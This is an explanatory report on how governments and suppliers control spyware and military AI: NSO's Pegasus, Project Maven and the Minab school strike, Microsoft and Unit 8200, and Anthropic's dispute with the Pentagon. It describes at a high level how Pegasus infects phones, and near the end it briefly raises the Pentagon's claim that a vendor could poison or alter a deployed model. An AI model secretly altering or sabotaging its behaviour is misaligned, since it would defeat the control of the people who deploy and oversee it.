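Spyware is software that secretly collects data from someone else's phone or computer. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Israel treats Pegasus as a military export, so NSO needs the defence ministry's approval for every foreign sale. This gives Israel a legal veto, whereas the American government relied on payments and requests to keep satellite pictures of its wars off the market. Despite this veto, researchers have repeatedly found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and political opponents in countries whose governments had bought it.

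### What Pegasus does and who buys it

An operator installs Pegasus remotely by exploiting a flaw in the phone's software. Some versions work only if the phone's owner taps a link. Others use zero-click attacks, which need no tap because they exploit a flaw in how the phone automatically processes incoming messages. The operator can then copy messages and pictures, track the phone's location, and switch on its microphone and camera. Pegasus can read even encrypted messages, because it reads them on the phone after the owner's apps have decrypted them. Spyware therefore gives governments back some of the access they lost when strong encryption spread.

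NSO says it sells only to government agencies, to fight terrorism and serious crime. At least eighteen foreign governments reportedly own Pegasus, according to Robinson's *How Israel's Pegasus Spyware Stoked the Surveillance Debate*, a Council on Foreign Relations explainer. Mexico reportedly used it to help catch the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán in 2016.

### Who decides at each step

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits it |
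|---|---|---|
| Building and updating Pegasus | NSO | Phone makers fix the flaws it exploits |
| Selling it to a particular government | Israel's defence ministry | Israeli law and foreign policy |
| Choosing whose phone to infect | The buying agency | The buyer's own laws and courts, and any numbers that NSO blocks |
| Ending the service | NSO, or the ministry if it lets a licence lapse | NSO loses revenue and Israel may offend a partner |

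Israel's defence ministry licenses sales under the Defense Export Control Act of 2007. According to The Times of Israel's *Fearing Russian response, Israel reportedly refused Ukraine requests for NSO spyware*, the ministry says it approves exports only to government bodies, for lawful use, to prevent and investigate crime and terrorism. The buyer signs a declaration stating who will use the product and for what. This is a weak check on a government that regards its critics as criminals or terrorists, because that government can sign and still target them.

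The ministry has much more power over whether Pegasus keeps working. The Times of Israel's *Saudi crown prince called Netanyahu to renew kingdom's NSO spyware license* summarises a New York Times investigation of one case. Saudi Arabia bought Pegasus in 2017 for an installation fee of $55 million. When its licence later expired, the ministry declined to renew it, citing Saudi abuse of the software, apparently meaning its reported use to track the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before his murder in 2018. Without a licence, NSO could not maintain the Saudi systems, and they began to crash.

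Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then called Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who ordered the ministry to solve the problem. That night a ministry official asked NSO to switch the systems back on. The company's compliance officer demanded a signed licence but accepted an email instead, and a courier delivered the stamped permit the next morning.

Because Pegasus needs constant maintenance, Israel could cut off a foreign intelligence service three years after the sale. It would have no such power over a product that runs without its maker, such as an AI model that a customer has downloaded. Even with Pegasus, officials who had refused to renew the licence because of abuse had to reverse their decision overnight once the prime minister wanted something from the customer.

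### Licences as diplomacy

At the time, Netanyahu was negotiating the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that normalised relations between Israel and several Arab states. The accords depended on Saudi Arabia letting Israeli airliners fly over it to reach the Gulf. Netanyahu's office called it "a complete lie" that he had offered foreign leaders such systems in return for political gains. In the quoted denial, his office did not say whether he ordered the Saudi renewal.

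The New York Times found similar cases elsewhere. According to Middle East Eye's *Pegasus*, the United Arab Emirates had cut security ties with Israel after a killing in the Emirates in 2010, and Israel offered the Emirati crown prince Pegasus in 2013. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that India got the spyware in 2017 as part of a $2 billion arms package and later voted with Israel to deny a Palestinian organisation observer status at a United Nations council. Mexico and Panama also began to vote with Israel on some matters after receiving Pegasus.

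These votes are weak evidence of a bargain because, as Robinson notes, other factors could have influenced them. India was also buying missiles and had its own reasons to improve relations. The Saudi case is stronger evidence because it includes a specific request and a reversal the same night, though it relies on unnamed sources.

NSO and Israeli officials deny any formal links between the company and the state beyond licensing. However, OCCRP's *Co-Founder of Controversial Spyware Firm Had Israeli Diplomatic Passport* reports that NSO co-founder Shalev Hulio entered Panama in 2013 on an Israeli diplomatic passport and said he would stay at the Israeli embassy.

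Israel also refused sales for diplomatic reasons. Ukraine had been asking for Pegasus since at least 2019, and a Ukrainian intelligence official said Washington supported the request. Israel declined, reportedly because it feared that Russia, which had troops in neighbouring Syria, would see the sale as an act of aggression. Ukraine's last reported request came in August 2021, about six months before the Russian invasion. A Ukrainian official later argued that the software could have helped Kyiv track Russia's preparations for the invasion.

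Estonia got further, making a $30 million down payment. The Guardian reported that NSO cancelled the deal several months after agreeing to it. According to Middle East Eye, the New York Times instead reported that Israel approved the sale, then barred Estonia from using Pegasus on any Russian number in the world after a senior Russian defence official intervened.

If the second account is right, Israel can control how a customer uses Pegasus when it cares enough. NPR reports that NSO also blocks its customers from targeting numbers in Israel, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Software can enforce these limits because telephone numbers begin with country codes, but Pegasus still infected the phones of about a dozen American diplomats who were using foreign numbers. Automatically blocking the targeting of journalists or opposition politicians would be much harder,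 since their telephone numbers don't identify them.

### The evidence of misuse

In July 2021 a group of news organisations called the Pegasus Project published its findings on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. The reporters identified 189 journalists and more than 600 politicians and officials on it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The numbers were concentrated in ten countries that had all been NSO customers. NSO said the list was not a list of Pegasus targets.

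Having its number on a list does not prove that a phone was hacked, so Amnesty International's Security Lab examined 67 of the phones. It searched their records for traces of earlier Pegasus attacks, such as the names of suspicious programs and the addresses of servers the phones had contacted. The lab found signs of infection on 23 phones and of attempted infection on 14 more. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in some cases because the owner had since replaced the phone.

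These 67 phones were not a random sample, so the result is weak evidence of how many of the 50,000 were infected. But on many of them, the first traces appeared soon after the time recorded beside the number on the list, sometimes within seconds. This timing is hard to explain if the list was unrelated to Pegasus.

Forensic tests can identify the spyware but usually not the customer. In Thailand, researchers confirmed Pegasus on the phones of at least 30 people, mostly activists, academics and lawyers, between October 2020 and November 2021, according to The Thaiger (2026), a Thai news site. They concluded that at least one Pegasus operator was probably working in Thailand, but did not name an agency. The narcotics police admitted in court that they had bought Pegasus for 247.5 million baht. They said their version worked only if the target clicked a link, and that they had stopped using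 it in October 2020 because they had no money to renew the licence.

Poland offers better evidence because a new government opened the previous one's files. In April 2024 the justice minister, Adam Bodnar, announced that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022 (Radio Kielce's *Minister sprawiedliwości w Kielcach o inwigilowaniu za pomocą Pegasusa*). The total does not separate criminal suspects from political opponents. In February 2026 prosecutors charged two former security chiefs with approving the spyware despite knowing of legal shortcomings, and both deny wrongdoing (Notes from Poland's *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (2026)). By December prosecutors had charged nine people (Starks's *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (2026)).

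In August 2026 Apple warned users in 110 countries that spyware had probably targeted them, and at least 14 of the warnings went to Serbian students, activists and opposition figures. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed that Pegasus had infected one student's iPhone. The attack used a flaw that the researchers believed Apple had fixed months earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*.

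In October Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the phone of Vladan Djokic, the rector of the University of Belgrade, who had supported protests against the government (KSAT, *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says*, 2026). Serbian authorities have denied being behind earlier attacks. Reuters could not establish who was responsible for the infections that became known after Apple's August warnings (Vicens, *More than a dozen Serbians targeted with mercenary spyware*, 2026).

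### What NSO can see

NSO's main defence is that only its customers operate Pegasus. It told the Pegasus Project that it had no insight into their specific intelligence activities, according to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*. The company also says it has ended several contracts over misuse. Both statements can be true if NSO investigates only after someone else finds an infected phone. Ending contracts would then protect few people in time, because targets of secret surveillance rarely learn they are being watched.

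NSO may know more than this. Amnesty told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company runs the servers that deliver the spyware and relay the data, and monitors its customers' systems. Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp, argued in court in 2024 that NSO operates the spyware itself. In December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, a reported target, alleged that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government collected.

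Tusk published no evidence with the allegation, and NSO did not respond to requests for comment. Even if NSO runs a relay, its staff may not be able to read the data passing through it, which could be encrypted. But a company that runs the relays and monitors its customers' systems could detect and stop at least some abuse, much as SpaceX can control terminals it has already sold.

Israel's defence ministry had no obvious reason to press NSO on this. Unnamed Israeli officials reportedly said that foreign policy interests outweighed human rights concerns in licensing. Israeli media reported that after the 2021 revelations, Israel cut the number of countries where its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. This reduced the number of possible abusers, but the remaining buyers could still choose their own targets.

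### The American blacklist, the executive order and the WhatsApp case

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, because the company had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and others. American companies now need a licence to export controlled goods or software to NSO, and officials will refuse it by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The listing makes it harder for NSO to build Pegasus but does not ban anyone from buying the spyware.

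In the United States, the FBI bought Pegasus, tested it extensively and considered using it, but decided not to deploy it. The bureau said it routinely examines such tools, partly to learn what risks they would pose in the wrong hands.

In March 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States, or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments. Agencies may still use other spyware, and they judge whether a product is allowed. The order puts pressure on spyware companies mainly because those that sell to abusive governments may lose the large American market.

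WhatsApp sued NSO in a California federal court over a 2019 attack on about 1,400 users. NSO claimed a foreign state's immunity because it acted for governments, but an appeals court rejected the claim in 2021. If the claim had succeeded, neither NSO nor its customers would have had to answer to the court.

In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the punitive award excessive. She reduced it to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, bringing the total to about $4.4 million. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, which probably mattered more to the company than the reduced damages. NSO has appealed.

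The injunction has proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had created test accounts and sent people malicious links. A Meta investigator described 23 accounts with technical signs of NSO testing, but Meta kept its detection methods secret so that spyware makers could not learn to evade them. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not "clear and convincing" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing similar information.

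The injunction also covers only one route into a phone. NSO's chief executive confirmed in court that the company looks for others, including through browsers and operating systems, according to WhatsApp's *Fighting Spyware* (2026).

### American owners and American customers

In 2025 an American investment group acquired NSO, which still operates from Israel under Israeli regulation, Vicens reports. That November NSO named David Friedman its chairman. Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and former ambassador to Israel, has promised to help rebuild the company's American business and recruit police agencies as customers. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024 to get off the blacklist. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, when WhatsApp urged the US government not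 to ease the restrictions.

The Trump administration has been more lenient towards NSO's rivals. In December 2025 it lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, the group of companies behind the spyware Predator. A US official said the three had taken steps to separate themselves from the group, according to Reuters' *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025). Intellexa's founder, the former Israeli intelligence official Tal Dilian, remained under sanctions.

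US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also sought spyware, signing a $2 million contract in 2024 with Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company that makes a Pegasus rival called Graphite. The Biden administration quickly paused the contract to check whether it complied with the executive order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, after an American private equity firm had bought Paragon, and closed it out in January 2026, according to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

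Paragon had marketed itself as more careful than NSO, but WhatsApp found in early 2025 that Paragon's spyware, Graphite, had been used to target about 90 WhatsApp users, including journalists and activists. Paragon said it ended its contract with Italian intelligence agencies after the authorities declined its offer to help check whether Graphite had been used against a journalist.

In April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress in a letter that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations, and had certified that it complied with the order. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) took this as a sign that ICE was using Graphite, but the letter did not name the tool. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reported that in May the Department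 of Homeland Security said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner. The department would not say whether ICE could still reach Paragon's tools through another company. In July Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, asked ICE to explain why it had bought spyware (CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*).

Lyons had also written that any use would comply with the constitution and go through ICE's lawyers. Summer Lee, one of the House Democrats who had questioned ICE, complained that he had not said whom the agency could target or what law allowed it to use spyware inside the United States. If NSO won the American police customers that Friedman wants, an Israeli export licence would not settle either question for them.

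## Project Maven: firms that withdrew from military AI and firms that replaced them

When the Pentagon began Project Maven, its first large effort to use commercial AI in war, it couldn't buy a finished product, as governments do with Pegasus. It needed companies to help build one. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," said Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who ran the project. This gave the companies' engineers a chance to refuse. Thousands of Google employees did so in 2018, and Google left, but the work continued without it. By 2026 Maven was helping American forces pick targets in Iran.

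### From drone video to target lists

Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Maven in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project used computer vision, in which software learns from labelled pictures to recognise objects in new ones. It began with 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

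Special operations troops in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. They later found some use for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom every human observer had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

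Maven's main product today is the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. AI models search drone and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects one, and the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

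In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. The army also used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine, and passed on 267 on its busiest day. A person still approves each target, as Cukor said, but one officer described the approvals to Manson as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### The protest at Google

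Google won its Maven contract in September 2017 and worked through an intermediary, ECS Federal, which helped keep its role quiet. After Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018, employees wrote to management. In their letter, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), they asked Google to cancel Maven and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

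More than 4,000 employees signed the letter and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). More than 700 academics signed a separate letter. Google replied that its work was "non-offensive" and that most employees had signed before it could explain the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. The protesters worried that software for finding objects in drone video could also help aim drone strikes, and Maven's later history shows they were right.

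On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would finish the 18-month Maven contract in March 2019 and not renew it. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives had played Maven down as a $9 million project, but the company had expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

A week later Google published AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The employees had asked for more. The principles might not have ruled out Maven itself, because a company could argue that software for labelling video is not a weapon and that its main purpose is not to injure anyone.

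### Who did the work afterwards

Other companies were willing to do the work. More than 100 had attended an event for potential suppliers in 2017, according to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. ECS Federal, Google's intermediary, stayed on and received three of the four contracts that Maven issued between September 2018 and February 2020, according to Pentagon inspector general figures summarised by the research group Tech Inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* shows a budget of $221 million for the project in fiscal 2020, the first full budget year after Google's exit.

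Microsoft and Amazon probably took over some of Google's role. Microsoft won subcontracts under ECS Federal worth about $30 million, and Amazon won subcontracts worth about $20 million, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*. Those subcontracts do not mention Maven, but others under the same deals do. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who tracks military contracts, inferred from this that both companies had joined the project.

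Palantir only partly replaced Google, though people often describe it as Google's replacement. Google had supplied image recognition, while Palantir built the platform that displays the results and combines them with other data. Palantir began work on a prototype in 2018, before Google's contract ended. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, also doubts that Palantir replaced Google, because public records do not show what work Amazon and Microsoft continued to do.

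Google's own algorithms also stayed in use. According to Kraus, the military used them in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and then another company maintained them. In early 2020 Apple bought that company and stopped its work on Maven. So for some months Google had no say over military software it had written.

The government did not have to compel anyone, through the Defense Production Act or otherwise, and it did not punish Google for leaving. Leung predicted in 2019 that researchers would lose influence over AI, even though the protests at Google seemed to show the opposite, and that forecast has held up well in the case of Maven.

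### What the refusal cost

The protest did have some effect. Kraus calls it a major setback for Maven. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom the military had mistaken for a threat, and one member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. That claim is doubtful, because the strike came more than two years after Google's contract ended, Apple's purchase had also held up the work, and nobody can know whether the software would have recognised the mistake. But losing Google's engineers plausibly slowed the project.

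The refusal also contributed to Google losing a chance at a much larger contract. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, about a thousand times the $9 million Maven contract. Google said it could not be sure the work would comply with its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

A company's refusal may also affect the terms of later contracts. After 2018, an AI company could cite Google's list of excluded uses as a precedent. The Pentagon at first accepted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its dealings with Anthropic, before the two fell out over them in 2026. But no public evidence shows that officials accepted those limits because of what had happened at Google, so this link is speculative.

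How much a company's refusal hampers the state depends mostly on how many substitutes the state has. When Google left in 2018, the Pentagon had plenty, and the software hardly worked yet. By early 2026, the Maven Smart System relied on Anthropic's Claude for its language-model features, because Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models. He promised never to let that happen again. This greater dependence is one likely reason the Pentagon threatened Anthropic after tolerating Google's departure.

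### Google's return to military work

Google soon returned to Pentagon work. In December 2022 it joined Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in winning shares of JEDI's successor, a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, according to Copp and O'Brien (2022) in *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*. Poulson, in *Google received another half million from the Pentagon to process aerial imagery*, found only about $2.89 million in early unclassified orders from the programme. But as the title indicates, some of Google's Pentagon money was again for analysing aerial images. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed Maven, described the episode with Google as all but resolved.

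On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of excluded uses, including weapons and surveillance, from its AI principles. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new text, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law. That July the Pentagon gave Google one of four AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in 2026 Google and other companies agreed to supply models for classified networks.

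The pledge lasted less than seven years. Hassabis and Manyika cited global competition over AI. The war in Ukraine had also made military work more respectable among American technology companies, and Google stood to earn a lot from it. It is hard to say which of these mattered most. The 2018 principles were a company policy, not a contract, so nobody outside Google could enforce them.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

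Microsoft went further than Google by cutting off a military customer that was already using its services. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic surveillance unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people in the company and in Israeli intelligence. Some of the intelligence sources said the recordings had helped prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

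Microsoft's terms of service ban the use of its products for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's storage and AI subscriptions but kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

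Some Microsoft employees had protested against its Israeli contracts for more than a year, and the company had dismissed several of them. Their pressure surely mattered, but Microsoft acted only after journalists produced specific evidence of a breach. In May it had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people, but admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

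Unit 8200 apparently moved its data elsewhere before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Storage is easy to replace, so Microsoft's decision probably did not end the surveillance, although it caused the unit some trouble and ended the company's own part in it.

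### Maven in the Iran war

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, that was ten times as many as was possible before the Maven Smart System. The total had reached 13,000 by 6 April, according to Manson and Chang in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*. These figures count targets hit with Maven's help, but don't measure how many the software proposed or how many were worth hitting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

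On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article relies largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described a series of failures.

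The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and satellite pictures from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

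Several checks that might have caught the error were weak or missing. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to review targets, and Maven cut work on the target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, though the investigators could not say why. Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90 percent, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one.

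The false record was older than Maven, and people approved the target, so none of this shows that an AI system chose to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Centcom, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to strike, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. But human approval is a much weaker safeguard than Cooper's description suggests when the person approves a target in minutes and wrongly believes that the software has checked the intelligence.

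A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the Minab strike, however, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was feasible, though it does not make the company liable for the strike.

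The Pentagon has said only that it is still investigating, and the White House has said only that the United States does not target civilians. United Nations investigators found in September that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, a summary of O'Connor's article by the Iranian news agency ABNA.

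### What suppliers could see

Centcom's version of Maven uses Claude, among other AI tools, to help suggest points of interest and speed up decisions. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He still said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies and that he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision.

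Those statements are in tension. Amodei could know what the policy required and what officials had told him, but if he could not see how the military used the model, he could not check whether that use followed the policy. Checking is even harder because Claude reaches Centcom's staff through Palantir's software, on classified networks that Anthropic cannot inspect.

Palantir is much closer, since some of its employees have security clearances and work inside Centcom's headquarters in Florida, where they keep the software running. Even so, Centcom's staff misunderstood what Maven checked, and nobody has said publicly that Palantir's employees noticed. Microsoft could see how much storage Unit 8200 was using and which services the unit had bought, but it said it had not looked at the content, and it learned from journalists what the recordings were.

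Suppliers could ask for more oversight in their contracts, such as an independent auditor with a security clearance, or a report after any strike that killed civilians explaining how the military used the product. The military would have good reasons to resist, since such records reveal targets and sources. Amodei did not ask for that kind of oversight in the interview, and said that policy was basically a matter for the military's decision makers.

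## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute over limits on use

Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise by contract not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. It never asked to inspect how the armed forces used the model. The Pentagon refused to make the promise, and in February 2026 it moved to exclude Anthropic from defence work as a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite rulings on that decision.

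### How a supplier became a security risk

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, including on classified networks. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always banned the two uses above, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At first the ban did not concern officials, who gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won one of four Pentagon AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

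Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov to do, and it has no technical means of enforcing the written limits on its use.

That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful purposes" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "all lawful purposes" clause in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

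Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in a long exchange of emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He defended the weapons limit on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection about weapons, but they would probably strengthen the one about surveillance, because they can extract more from the same data.

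Michael accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain", referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but this arrangement would have involved the supplier in individual operations, which a flat ban does not. An officer facing an attack also has no time to call the company. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it.

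At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

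Under Rozenshtein's reading of the Act, the second threat had some legal force because Claude Gov's limits were only contractual. The government never tested that reading.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. In a later post, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

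The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about what the orders meant for them. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth.

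### The two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Both allow an agency to exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor, but they require officials to consider milder measures first.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
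| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Purchases covered | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Where a supplier can challenge it | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
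| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful (25 September 2026) |

Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She decided the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

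Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company making this claim must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. For evidence of this, Lin relied on the officials' own words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo among the reasons its risk level had risen.

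The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly, and Lin found that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and nobody mentioned a designation until the dispute was in the newspapers. This is the most debatable part of her ruling. Hegseth's ultimatum demanded that Anthropic accept a contract clause, not that it stop talking, which suggests that the refusal mattered at least as much as the publicity. Lin answered that the government had undermined the explanation that it was responding to the refusal, because it argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, a risk that signing would not have removed.

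The government's security case had also narrowed. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model installed on Pentagon systems does not change and that the company can't access it to alter it or shut it down. Any new version has to replace the old one entirely, after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining objection was that it did not trust the company.

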